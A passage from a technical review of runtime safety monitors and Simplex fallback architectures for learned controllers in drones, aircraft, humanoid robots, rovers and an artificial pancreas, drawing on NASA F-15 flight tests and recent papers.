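where x is the list of current measurements, μ is their normal average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each signal varies and how the signals vary together. In an invented example, an actuator's command and the plant's response have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, D² is only 4.2, because a large command normally produces a large response. If the command is two standard deviations high and the response half a standard deviation low, D² is 32. Neither signal would look alarming alone, but together they suggest a weakened actuator.

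For two normally distributed signals, the squared Mahalanobis distance D² exceeds a threshold c with probability e^(−c/2). At ten independent samples a second, a threshold of 27.3 gives an average of one false alarm a day. This calculation relies on a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance. A plant with several modes, such as climbing and hovering, produces several clusters of data, and a test that treats them as one can accept a faulty state that lies in the empty space between them.

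*Temporal-logic monitors* check rules about order and time. A hypothetical rule for the drone might require that whenever its tilt exceeds 20 degrees, the tilt falls below 10 degrees within 0.3 seconds. The monitor starts a timer when the tilt passes 20 degrees, cancels it when the tilt drops below 10 and raises an alarm if the timer runs out. It can also report the margin by which the drone met the rule. If the smallest tilt within the 0.3 seconds was 7 degrees, the margin is 3 degrees. A margin that shrinks from one manoeuvre to the next is itself a warning. Temporal-logic rules can also describe patterns that no limit on size would catch, such as a control surface reversing direction five times in two seconds.

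A correctly built temporal-logic monitor determines exactly whether the measurements it receives satisfy its rule. Its verdict can still be misleading if the rule or the sensors are poor, and it can miss a violation that occurs between samples taken too far apart. The verdict may also come late, since the drone's timer alone uses 0.3 of the 0.5 seconds available.

A *conformal threshold* is set from recorded flights, without assumptions about the shape of the noise. The engineer records an anomaly score for each of n fault-free flights, such as the highest value of D² during the flight, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. To limit false alarms to a proportion α of flights, the engineer sets the threshold to the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 flights and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The next fault-free flight has at most a 5% chance of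 exceeding it, whatever the distribution of the scores. Limiting false alarms to one flight in a thousand would need at least 999 recorded flights.

The guarantee requires the new flight to be *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Winter weather, a worn motor or a replacement controller breaks this condition, and the engineer has to calibrate again. Successive samples from a single flight also break it, so the example uses one score per flight. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so even a random number used as the score would satisfy it while detecting nothing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related use, in which perception components pass on conformal error bounds with their observations so that later stages do not treat an uncertain reading as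 fact.

### The neural network on NASA's F-15

In the 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that learned during flight to compensate for damage. The engineers imitated damage by freezing one half of the horizontal tail (the stabilator) or altering the response of the canards (small wings ahead of the main ones). Larson, Burken and colleagues report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that the network ran on a processor with no backup, and that the main worry was a *hardover*, a sudden and sustained command that drives a control surface away from its proper position. The pilot required that disengaging the network never disturb trimmed flight by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

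The original monitor had fixed limits on angles, rates and accelerations. In the simulator, a nose-up hardover made it disengage the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the load to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the monitor did nothing. The limits applied to the aircraft's motion, which changes only after a bad command has taken effect.

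The engineers then added a *floating limiter*, which monitors the network's commands instead. It surrounds the command with a window that slowly follows it. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the actuators allow. A command that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge, where the limiter slows it, turns off the network's learning and starts a counter. If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the conventional controller takes over. In the same simulated hardovers, the limiter held the excursion to about 2.3 g.

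Larson and colleagues tested the limiter by inserting a hardover at every half-second of a simulated manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 runs. In one case with a canard failure, the vertical load peaked at about 2.5 g with the limiter and 11 g without it. Without the limiter, the calculated load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit. The team flew test conditions that took any part of the airframe above 80% of its design limit only if further analysis with recorded pilot inputs cleared them.

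After the largest tail and canard failures, the limiter sometimes raised a false alarm and disengaged the network within a few time steps, because correcting severe damage takes fast, sustained commands that resemble a hardover. The engineers reduced the problem by using a tight setting before a failure, a looser one for the three seconds after it and another once the aircraft had settled. They could do this because they injected each failure themselves and tuned the limiter to its type and size. After real damage, a monitor would have to recognise the failure before it could loosen its limits.

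A second group at NASA tried to measure how reliable the network itself was. Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, use Bayesian statistics to calculate an error band around the network's output from its weights and training history. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the correct output lies within the band with 95% probability. In their simulations, the band stayed narrow in normal flight and widened when a control surface jammed. It was widest, with large waves in the output, when the damage brought the aircraft close to instability. In a further simulation by Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, the band widened when a canard failed and narrowed again as the network adapted.

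In slides from *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin (2006) states that NASA tested the tool on the F-15 and shows high confidence alongside small control errors after a tail failure. None of the three accounts gives an alarm threshold, a false-alarm rate or a detection delay, so the tool's value as a monitor remains unproven. A wide band is also ambiguous because it appears both when the network is adapting to real damage and when the network itself is causing the problem.

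The flights suggest that such thresholds can miss an oscillation. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports formation flights by two pilots with one half of the stabilator frozen. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response. But in two of the three failure cases, one pilot met a rolling oscillation that his own corrections sustained, and he rated fine sideways control at 7 on a scale where 10 means loss of control. The network did not correct the oscillation because its learning had a dead zone, a range of errors too small to trigger adaptation. The engineers had set the dead zone at 120% of the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres, and the roll errors stayed inside it even during the oscillation.

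The dead zone governed learning and did not raise alarms. However, an alarm limit set in the same way on the same error would not have triggered, because the error's size looked normal and the danger lay in its repeated reversals. A temporal rule that counted these reversals might have caught the problem. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recommend a smaller dead zone but warn of the same trade-off between misses and false alarms, since it would make the system more sensitive to small errors.

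Monitoring single weights would not have been enough to identify the oscillation either. The largest contributor to the oscillation was one pitch weight that fed rolling motion into the pitch command. That weight was fairly high in the same pilot's third flight too, but a weight in the roll network offset it and there was no oscillation. However, in a simulator session without any failure, Larson and colleagues saw four yaw weights grow throughout each test. Their effect stayed small, but this is the drift described earlier, and only a display of the weights would have revealed it.

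### Predicting a humanoid's fall

A monitor has much less time on a walking robot. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor trained for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The robot's fallback controller is a balancing program, and the monitor estimates whether that program could still bring the robot to a steady upright stance within three seconds. It therefore predicts whether a timed rule will be violated rather than measuring how well the robot is walking.

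The monitor is a neural network that takes 69 numbers describing the robot's posture and motion and outputs a score. A low score means recovery is likely. Distillation provides a second number, the uncertainty. The supervisor starts the balancing program when the score exceeds −0.2 or the uncertainty exceeds 0.2, so it treats an unfamiliar state as dangerous until the robot is steady again.

Training examples near the boundary between recovering and falling were hard to find. Placing a simulated robot directly in random postures can push its feet through the floor and corrupt the physics. Feng and colleagues instead trained an exploring program that used small changes to the robot's hip movements and pushes of up to 50 newtons to steer it into states where the monitor's prediction was uncertain but did not already strongly indicate a fall. They then ran the balancing program from those states,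 recorded the outcomes and retrained the monitor over 30 rounds.

The test used states from ordinary simulated runs and states after an unfamiliar disturbance, a steady push of 100 newtons on the pelvis, torso or foot for one second. The correct answer for each pushed state came from running the balancing program 100 times from that state.

| Measure | Ordinary states | Unfamiliar pushes |
|---|---|---|
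| States judged recoverable that really were | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Recoverable states that the monitor recognised | 95.6% | 89.3% |
| F1 score, which combines the two | 0.957 | 0.918 |

The monitor did worse under unfamiliar pushes mostly because it was too cautious, which is the preferable kind of error for a safety monitor. Much of its performance came from exploration. In one training run, the share of recoverable states it recognised under the hardest pushes rose from 42.5% to 87.1%. A version that estimated the probability of failure directly did worse under unfamiliar pushes, with an F1 score of 0.799. Because the team balanced the pushed states by difficulty, these percentages are not error rates for everyday walking.

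Closed-loop simulations subjected the walking robot to brief pushes of up to 250 newtons, with 4,096 trials at each setting. The monitor raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking or under the gentlest pushes. Under the most severe pushes, which lasted up to 0.3 seconds, the robot fell in 12.2% of trials without the monitor and 8.9% with it. The monitor predicted every fall, so most of the falls happened because the robot did not recover after a correct warning. Feng and colleagues attribute the remainder mainly to the large random variations in their simulator.

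The average *lead time* under the most severe pushes was 0.58 seconds, or 29 steps of the 50 Hz controller. Lead time runs from when the score reaches 0.9, a confident prediction of a fall, to when the torso hits the ground. It is therefore the time available to soften the impact, for example by bracing, and does not show how early the balancing program started. The average also does not show the shortest warnings, which matter most.

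The false alarm rate depended heavily on the controller being supervised. With the healthy walking program and the most severe pushes, the supervisor intervened in 20.2% of trials. At most 12.2% of trials would have ended in a fall without intervention, so about two in five interventions were unnecessary. Feng and colleagues also tested a degraded walking program with heavy sensor noise and blackouts. Even without pushes, it fell in 35.0% of trials. The supervisor cut this to 10.6% but intervened in 93.3% of trials.

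All these figures come from simulation. The test on a real robot was only a demonstration, and Feng and colleagues call the monitor uncalibrated, meaning its scores do not correspond to measured probabilities. For a team planning to use the monitor, pushing a real robot repeatedly and counting the falls it misses would be more useful than improving the simulation results by another percentage point.

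### Failures of the monitor itself

A monitor that uses the same sensors as the controller is subject to the same sensor errors. If a drone's tilt sensor sticks at zero, the controller treats the drone as level, and a monitor using that reading can't detect the mistake. On the real G1, the recoverability monitor depends on estimates of the body's speed and height, which a small neural network computes from the robot's own sensors. If those estimates are wrong, the robot could enter a dangerous state while the monitor's score stays low.

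The usual way to guard against sensor faults is to give the monitor its own sensors. This works best when they use a different physical principle, such as a camera that checks the tilt sensor, because two identical sensors can ice up together. The monitor should also run on a different processor from the adaptive controller. On the F-15, according to slides by Bosworth, the adaptive algorithm had its own processor, while the control laws ran in a system with four redundant channels. The safety monitors ran in the flight control computers, so a crash of the adaptive algorithm's processor would not have stopped them.

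Deliberately false measurements are harder to handle than those from a broken sensor because an attacker can choose them to look consistent. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies learned controllers in mobile phone networks, where many measurements come from handsets that anyone can buy. An attacker may not even need false measurements, since a group of phones can create a real overload and report it truthfully. Checking that the messages are authentic will not catch this.

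Al-Eryani considers a monitor that interrupts the controller only when its measurements show that the plant has left a fixed trigger region. The paper proves that if an attacker can falsify q measurement channels, the monitor can keep the plant safe only if, after any 2q channels are removed, the rest still determine the safety-relevant quantities. Without measurement noise, this condition is also sufficient.

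The factor of two can be seen in a tank with two thermometers, one reading 50 degrees and the other 90, when an attacker controls one of them. The tank may be at either temperature, and no calculation can determine which. A third thermometer settles it by majority. Tolerating one false channel therefore requires enough sensors that the temperature could still be measured after losing any two. When this condition fails, a more sensitive detector or more training data cannot help, because a safe and an unsafe plant produce exactly the same readings.

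A monitor can tolerate more false channels if it checks only whether the plant is safe, which can take fewer measurements than reconstructing the plant's full state. In Al-Eryani's reference network, this raised the tolerable number from one to two for a rule about outages in each cell, and to three for a rule about total load. Placing a few measurements beyond the attacker's reach also helps. In one network layout, three trusted counters inside the base station raised the number from two to six. A monitor that depends entirely on messages from the components it supervises can tolerate no false channels.

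These numbers come from one small modelled network in a single-author company preprint, and Al-Eryani notes that a model error of a fraction of a per cent can change the calculated number threefold. The general condition is more useful, but it does not stop an attacker who can push the plant itself to the trigger point from forcing a switch to the fallback controller at will.

Alarms can also fail because people stop responding to them. If a monitor raises one false alarm a day and the plant has one real fault a year, only about one alarm in 366 is genuine. An operator who has investigated a hundred false alarms has reason to expect that the next will be false too. Automatic switching doesn't depend on the operator's judgement, but every false alarm then interrupts the plant's work, and the staff may turn the monitor off.

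Using two alarm levels eases the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. In the cumulative-sum example, crossing a threshold of 8 could start detailed recording about every half-hour, and the system would hand over control only at 11.8, which is reached 0.8 seconds later on average. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) recommends linking each safety requirement to a measurable signal, a predetermined action and a named owner for escalation. That helps with rare alarms, but people will not attend to the 900 false alarms a day that a threshold of 5 produces, even if the duty is assigned to them.

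Designers also need to measure the monitor's error rates instead of deriving them from convenient assumptions. Al-Eryani describes earlier work in which Kaczmarek treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor. Kaczmarek uses measured rates of misses and false alarms, and a measured range of delays, to calculate a limit on the risk of failure. This method suits accidental faults but not attacks, because an attacker has no fixed error rate.

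If n independent trials of a monitor produce no errors, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The humanoid's monitor raised no false alarms in 4,096 undisturbed trials, so by this rule its false-alarm rate is below about 0.07% per trial for that kind of simulated walking. To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of faults, a team has to inject about 300 faults, and the monitor has to detect all of them. The injected faults also have to resemble real ones. NASA's engineers inserted hardovers throughout their simulated manoeuvres, but the problem one pilot encountered in flight was a slow rolling oscillation.

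## Switching to a fallback controller and back

The Simplex architecture, whose motto is "using simplicity to control complexity", is the best-known design for handing a plant to its fallback controller in time. It limits what the operating controller may do instead of verifying it. Zheng and colleagues recommend it for learned controllers because realistic ones still cannot be completely verified.

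The supervisor's *decision module* chooses between the two controllers. At every control step, the operating controller proposes a command. If the fallback could still keep the plant safe after that command, the decision module allows the command. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. The rule doesn't depend on how the operating controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without redoing the safety proof. Simplex began as a way to upgrade control software on running plants.

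### The recoverable region

Checking that the next state is safe isn't enough, because plants have momentum. A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed has not hit anything yet, but no driver can save it. The decision module therefore checks each command against the recoverable region. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this region for a plant that moves in steps. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows state s after command a, let β(s) be the fallback's command in state s, and let U be the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

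- R contains no state in U.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

The second condition means that the fallback never drives the plant out of R. The system switches to the fallback whenever the operating controller proposes a command a that would take the plant to a state f(s, a) outside R. A plant that starts in R then stays there, because every accepted command leads to a state in R and so does every command from the fallback. This holds however badly the operating controller performs, provided the model f is correct.

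Engineers can rarely compute the largest such set. Any smaller set that meets both conditions is just as safe, but the supervisor will interrupt some harmless commands near the set's edge. For a plant with linear dynamics and linear limits, an optimisation program can produce a fallback controller and such a set together. Phan and colleagues did this for a pole balanced on a moving cart. Their set contains the states with xᵀPx ≤ 1, where x lists the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning rate, and P is a table of fixed numbers. Testing whether a state is in the set takes a few multiplications.

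Their simulated rover has a region simple enough to work out by hand. The rover is a disc that drives through a field of obstacles to a target, with 32 distance sensors around its edge. Its fallback starts by braking to a stop, so a state is recoverable if the rover can still stop in time:

distance ≥ clearance + v²/(2 × braking) + sensor allowance

The required clearance is 0.2 m, the brakes slow the rover by 1.6 m/s², and an allowance of 0.01 m covers obstacles that stick out between two sensors' lines of sight. At the top speed of 0.8 m/s, the braking distance is 0.64/3.2 = 0.2 m, so the fallback must take over at about 0.41 m from an obstacle. At half that speed, 0.26 m is enough.

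### Three ways to check a command

The decision module has to find out whether the proposed command keeps the plant in the recoverable region. Three methods are common.

| Method | What the supervisor computes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-step simulation | The single next state that the model predicts | Ignores noise and model error |
| Reachability analysis | A set that contains every possible next state | Takes more computing, and the set may be too large |
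| Barrier certificate | The value of a formula that measures the remaining margin | Somebody has to find and prove the formula |

*One-step simulation* applies the proposed command to a model of the plant and tests whether the resulting state lies in the region. Phan and colleagues use it for the rover, which covers 0.08 m in each 0.1-second step at full speed. If the rover heads straight for an obstacle, the fallback takes over at a reading between 0.41 and 0.49 m, because the simulated next reading is below 0.41 m. Each tenth of a second of detection delay adds another 0.08 m of travel.

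*Reachability analysis* predicts a set of possible states instead of a single state. Suppose the rover measures a distance of 0.45 m and a speed of 0.70 m/s. If it keeps its speed, the next distance is 0.38 m, which is above the limit of about 0.36 m at that speed, so one-step simulation accepts the command. If the distance could be wrong by 0.02 m and the speed by 0.05 m/s, the next distance in the worst case is about 0.36 m, which is below the limit of 0.39 m at the higher speed. Reachability analysis includes this case and rejects the command.

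Exact sets of reachable states soon become too complicated to store, so the computation encloses each one in a simpler shape. That shape includes states the plant cannot reach, and this excess grows from step to step. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the excess causes unnecessary handovers and that tight calculations for nonlinear plants are usually too slow to run during operation. For linear plants, the computation can be fast. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), it took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop for seven simulated robots under random disturbances.

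A *barrier certificate* is a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot fall from positive to negative while the fallback is in charge. For the rover driving straight at an obstacle, a suitable function is

h = d − 0.21 − v²/3.2

where d is the distance and v the speed. Under full braking, h stays constant because the rover needs less braking distance as it gets closer. If the rover keeps going at 0.8 m/s, h falls by 0.08 in one step, so the supervisor must switch once h is below 0.08. That corresponds to 0.49 m, the same answer as the simulation gave.

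On most plants, h does not fall in a straight line. Damare, Roy and colleagues, in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, predict its value one control step ahead from its current value and its rates of change. They then subtract λ, the largest error this prediction can have:

switch if h + η h′ + (η²/2) h″ + … − λ ≤ 0

Here η is the length of the step, and h′ and h″ are the first and second derivatives of h under the proposed command. The bound λ holds only within the plant's normal operating limits, so the supervisor also switches if the state could cross those limits during the step. At runtime, these checks only require evaluating some polynomials.

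Damare and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. They measured how early the rule switches by using a controller that kept pushing the voltage up. Over 100 runs, the fallback took over after 127.4 steps on average. Without it, the voltage broke the limit after 130.2 steps on average, so the rule switched only about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the violation. That is a good result for a barrier certificate, which has a reputation for switching too early, but the calculation assumes exact equations without noise. The method they used to find the certificate also works only for plants whose equations are polynomial or can be rewritten as polynomials.

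Designers can also use barrier certificates and reachability analysis to establish the recoverable region. A designer might spend hours on a reachability proof before the plant goes into service, then use one-step simulation during operation to check whether each command would keep the plant in that region.

### Returning control

In the original Simplex design, the fallback stayed in charge until a person re-enabled the operating controller. Requiring a person to do this is reasonable after a software crash, but a learned controller may have been replaced because of one bad proposal in an otherwise good run. Phan and colleagues therefore added a rule for switching back automatically.

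The rover switches back to its operating controller when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. This distance is the 0.41 m limit at full speed plus 0.4 m, which the rover can cover in five steps. If the rover switched back at 0.41 m and the operating controller was still steering toward the obstacle, the fallback could have to take over again on the next step. The extra 0.4 m guarantees at least four steps without another handover. The calculation uses the top speed even when the rover is moving slowly, because the operating controller may accelerate.

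The return distance does not affect safety, since the decision module still checks the first command after the return. But it does affect how often the controllers alternate, and frequent switching can make some plants unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Phan and colleagues found that their results did not depend much on the exact distance.

For the pole and an artificial pancreas, the supervisor instead simulates the operating controller for ten steps and returns control if none of its commands would trigger the fallback. This test suits a controller that has improved in the meantime, because it checks what the controller would do now. It also depends more heavily on the model, which has to be right for ten steps instead of one.

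A supervisor can also set a minimum dwell time for the fallback. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024), the supervisor switches to the fallback before the state reaches the edge of the safe region and keeps it in control for a fixed number of steps, enough to bring the plant well inside that region. This gives the learned controller some room for mistakes when it resumes. Both controllers run all the time, so the fallback's command is available immediately.

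### Retraining in shadow mode

A controller that regains control unchanged may repeat its mistake. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain the neural network while the fallback controller drives the rover. The network runs in shadow mode, proposing an action at each step, and a model predicts where that action would have taken the rover. They use *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the network to collect more of a numerical reward. An action that would have left the recoverable region receives a reward of −20,000, and reaching the target receives 10,000. Every other step loses 1 point plus 20 points per metre of distance from the target.

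The researchers trained the network for 5 million steps, then ran the complete system from 10,000 random starting positions. The fallback took over in 456 runs and controlled the system for 70,974 steps, each of which produced one update to the network. To measure the effect of these updates, the researchers tested the network without the fallback at several stages, using the same 1,000 starting positions each time.

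| Result in 1,000 test runs | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended with an unsafe proposal | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Average return (total reward per run) | −9,137 | −9,969 | −5,315 | −684 |

By the end of retraining, the network was better on every measure. After 20,000 updates, it made fewer unsafe proposals than before retraining, but its average return was worse, probably partly because more runs timed out. A rover that stays 3 metres from its target for all 500 steps loses 30,500 points, more than the penalty for an unsafe proposal. A team that released the network at that point would have had a safer rover that often timed out. Even the final version made an unsafe proposal in 8 of 1,000 runs, so it still needed the fallback.

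Continuing the original training for another 3 million steps helped much less than retraining. The network still made unsafe proposals in 78 runs and reached the target in 879. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to the retraining data, much of which lay close to the switching boundary. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of retraining, because they also recorded the network's proposals while it was driving. At roughly 140 steps a run, 10,000 runs supply about 1.4 million new samples, far more than one would infer from the number of updates. The obstacles were also in the same places throughout training and testing.

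The experiment's most important limit is that it used the same model to simulate the rover and to predict the outcome of each proposed action. It therefore didn't test model error, which would affect both the safety check and the retraining. For example, if the real brakes had half their assumed strength, the rover would need 0.4 m to stop from full speed. After a handover 0.41 m from the obstacle, it would stop 1 cm away instead of 21 cm.

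Physical damage can likewise invalidate a recoverable region calculated for the undamaged plant. Wang and colleagues' RSimplex therefore also switches controllers when the residual exceeds a threshold, even if the state is still well inside the region. The fallback has to tolerate the damage too, and its region has to include a margin for it. For the rover, this would mean calculating the handover distance with the weakest brakes the designer allows for.

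Another way to deal with model error is to retrain on the real machine. Cao and colleagues start with a network trained in simulation and let it keep learning on the plant, with the fallback ready to take over. They tested this on a cart with a pole and on a real four-legged robot. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) describes a similar system, in which the fallback steers the robot back to an inner region and the network learns from the recorded recovery. Using real data removes the simulator's errors from the retraining but not from the fallback, which in Cao and colleagues' design still relies on a physical model.

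The designs differ in what the network should learn from a rejected command. Phan and colleagues compared two methods on the pole. When they replaced each unsafe action in the training data with the fallback's action, the trained network proposed an unsafe action in all 1,000 test runs. When they kept the unsafe action and attached a penalty, it proposed none. The results were the same with two training algorithms and when the replacements were random safe actions. A network that trains only on corrected actions has no data showing that its original actions were bad.

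Cao and colleagues nevertheless use replacement. Their reward already falls as the plant nears the edge of the safe region, before any action is unsafe, which may be why replacement suits their design. Damare and colleagues combine the two approaches, recording the network's unsafe action with a penalty and then adding the fallback's actions. They retrained their microgrid controller on five starting states constructed to make it fail. The network still failed from some of these states when the return rule kept the fallback in charge for 40 steps in total. It failed from none of them with 70 or 95 steps, though five states are a very small test.

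### When the fallback cannot undo harm

The rover's fallback can always stop the rover. The fallback for an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and pumps in insulin, is much weaker. It can turn off the pump, but it cannot remove insulin already in the body. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose), and the glucose level keeps falling for some time after the pump stops.

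The recoverable region must therefore account for past doses. Phan and colleagues call a state recoverable if glucose never drops below 4 mmol/L with the pump off. They check this by simulating the patient without further insulin until glucose starts to rise again. In an invented example, glucose is at 6.0 mmol/L and earlier doses will lower it by another 1.8, to a minimum of 4.2, so the state is recoverable. A further dose that lowers glucose by 0.4 would bring the minimum to 3.8. The supervisor has to block this dose while the patient's reading is still normal, because stopping the pump later would not prevent the drop.

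In one experiment, the network was deliberately given too little training, only 107,000 steps, and then run with the fallback and retraining from 10,000 random starting states. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and never again. When the network was tested without the fallback from 1,000 starting states, it reached an unrecoverable state in every run before retraining and in none afterwards. Its average return rose from 824 to 2,402.

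The improvement is large partly because the original network was so poor. The paper's count of 61 updates is also hard to explain, because the network gets an update at every step under the fallback, so each of the 250 runs should have produced at least one. The simulated patient followed simple linear equations, ate no meals and had the same parameters during retraining and testing. The experiment shows that the switching rule can work with a fallback that only stops further harm, but it is not evidence about real patients, whose response to insulin varies.

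Turning off the insulin pump protects only against low glucose. Without insulin, glucose eventually rises too high, a danger that the definition of a recoverable state does not cover. This kind of fallback is therefore safe only for a limited time, after which the operating controller or a person has to take over again.

Some fallbacks end the mission. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, study a six-rotor drone whose fallback cuts the thrust and opens a parachute. The drone cannot switch back afterwards, so every false alarm ends the flight. They train the switching rule by reinforcement learning, with a penalty of 1 for leaving the permitted flight envelope and a smaller penalty α for opening the parachute. If the parachute always kept the drone inside the envelope, the best rule would be to open it roughly when the chance of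 leaving exceeds α. With α = 0.1, the rule would open the parachute at a 10% risk, and nine out of ten openings at that risk would be unnecessary.

Lazarus and colleagues use a simple weighted sum of flight measurements to decide when to switch, because a neural network would need verification too. In their experiments, the weighted sum consistently did better than a rule that engineers had designed by hand. But a rule that balances penalties allows some risk of leaving the envelope, which the Simplex rule prevents as long as its model is right.

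A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. For a group of aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in circles that do not cross, which keeps the aircraft apart while people decide what to do, until fuel runs low.

### When no verified fallback exists

Simplex guarantees safety only if the fallback controller is verified, and engineers who cannot verify the operating controller may not be able to verify a fallback either. For linear plants with linear limits, the optimisation described earlier produces a verified fallback. Mehmood and colleagues note that no direct method exists for nonlinear plants. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) observe in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that many papers on Simplex assume a verified fallback.

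Mehmood and colleagues answer with a design called *Black-Box Simplex*, which verifies individual plans during operation instead of verifying the fallback in advance. Each control step goes as follows:

1. The operating controller proposes one command.
2. An unverified backup planner builds a sequence of commands that starts with the proposed one and should end in a permanently safe condition, such as standing still.
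3. The decision module checks the whole sequence by simulation, or by reachability analysis if the plant is uncertain.
4. If the sequence is safe, the decision module stores it and applies the first command. If it is unsafe or the check takes too long, the decision module applies the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

For the rover, an acceptable sequence might be one more step forward followed by braking until it stops. After that step, the braking commands remain stored as a plan the decision module has already checked. The plant therefore always has a safe plan, even if both controllers produce only unusable commands from then on. The proof requires a correct checker, an accurate model and a safe plan at the start.

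The supervisor could meet this guarantee by rejecting every command. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the operating controller stays in charge throughout if each of its commands leaves a safe plan available, the planner always finds such a plan, and the checker accepts every safe plan. The planner's quality thus affects performance but not safety.

Black-Box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16s that start around a circle and fly towards the opposite side. The backup planner used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, below the 500-foot limit for a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet. In a case with four aircraft,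 the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, whereas Black-Box Simplex allowed a separation of 1,600 feet and so diverted them much less from their direct routes.

A margin of half a foot is acceptable only because the simulated aircraft behaved exactly as the checker predicted. In real flight, the checker would have to allow for wind. Stored commands do not react to disturbances, so the range of positions the aircraft could be in grows with every second of the plan, and it becomes harder to find a plan that leaves enough room for all of them.

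Computing time is a further obstacle. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. In those two seconds, one processor could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight for all fifteen aircraft, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Using several processors would help, and so would faster code, since the program was written in Python. If a check runs out of time, the aircraft remain safe on their stored plan but stop making progress on their mission.

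Black-Box Simplex therefore resolves only part of the objection. Engineers no longer have to prove that a controller is safe in every state, but they still have to find a condition in which the plant can remain indefinitely. Such a condition may not exist for the pancreas or for a drone with an almost empty battery.

### Enlarging the proven region during operation

A verified fallback may be able to recover the system from a much larger region than the one covered by its proof. A monitor that relies on the proof then makes unnecessary handovers, which reduce performance. Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the proven region only where the operating controller would take the system.

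Their smallest example is a quantity x that must stay between −3 and 8 and moves up or down by 2 in each step. The initial proof covers the range [−1, 2]. When the operating controller proposes a move from 2 to 4, the supervisor calculates what the fallback would do from 4. The fallback would bring x back into the proven range, so the supervisor extends that range to [−1, 4] and allows the move.

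A proposed move to 6 fails this test because from there the fallback would let x rise past 8. The supervisor then tries to repair the fallback by searching for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the proven range. Two "down" commands bring x from 6 to 4, so the supervisor adds them to the fallback as a patch. A second repair extends the range to 8, the safety limit. The supervisor verifies each patch before using it, and no patch changes the fallback's behaviour in states that were already proven safe.

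Maderbacher and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racing car whose fallback controller steers to the middle of the road and stops. On the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks, most of the new proofs came in the first lap, and after that the number settled at about 40 per lap. Covering more states with each proof reduces the number of proofs needed but makes each one harder to obtain. When the team enlarged the area around each new state from 0.25 to 1 unit, the number of extensions over seven and a half laps fell from 2,945 to 803, but fallback interventions rose from 123 to 268.

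The first proof took about 20 minutes and each extension less than a second. Even checking against the existing region took about 10 milliseconds, too long for the hypothetical drone that needs a command every 5 milliseconds. On a system that fast, the fallback would have to take over while another computer worked on the proof, and the larger region would be available only the next time. Repairs took 4 hours for ten laps of Spielberg and 18 hours for Silverstone. Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making repairs in a simulator before the system goes into service. Their model let the car change speed instantly, so a more realistic model would need harder proofs.

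A larger region does not help if the operating controller is actually unsafe. In a second test, a controller kept filling two connected water tanks regardless of their levels. The supervisor soon finished its proofs, but the fallback still had to close the valve repeatedly to prevent an overflow.

Jäger and colleagues calculate regions in advance for several fallbacks under different conditions, such as different curvatures of a robot's path. During operation, the supervisor assembles the region that fits the current conditions. The supervisor can also switch fallbacks during a recovery. In tests that included a real wheeled robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. This method is much faster than proving new states during operation, but it covers only conditions that the engineers anticipated.

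### Correcting single commands

Instead of replacing the operating controller, a supervisor can change its unsafe commands as little as possible. Engineers call this a *safety filter*. It usually works with a barrier function h like the rover's and chooses the permitted command u closest to the proposed one. A command is permitted if

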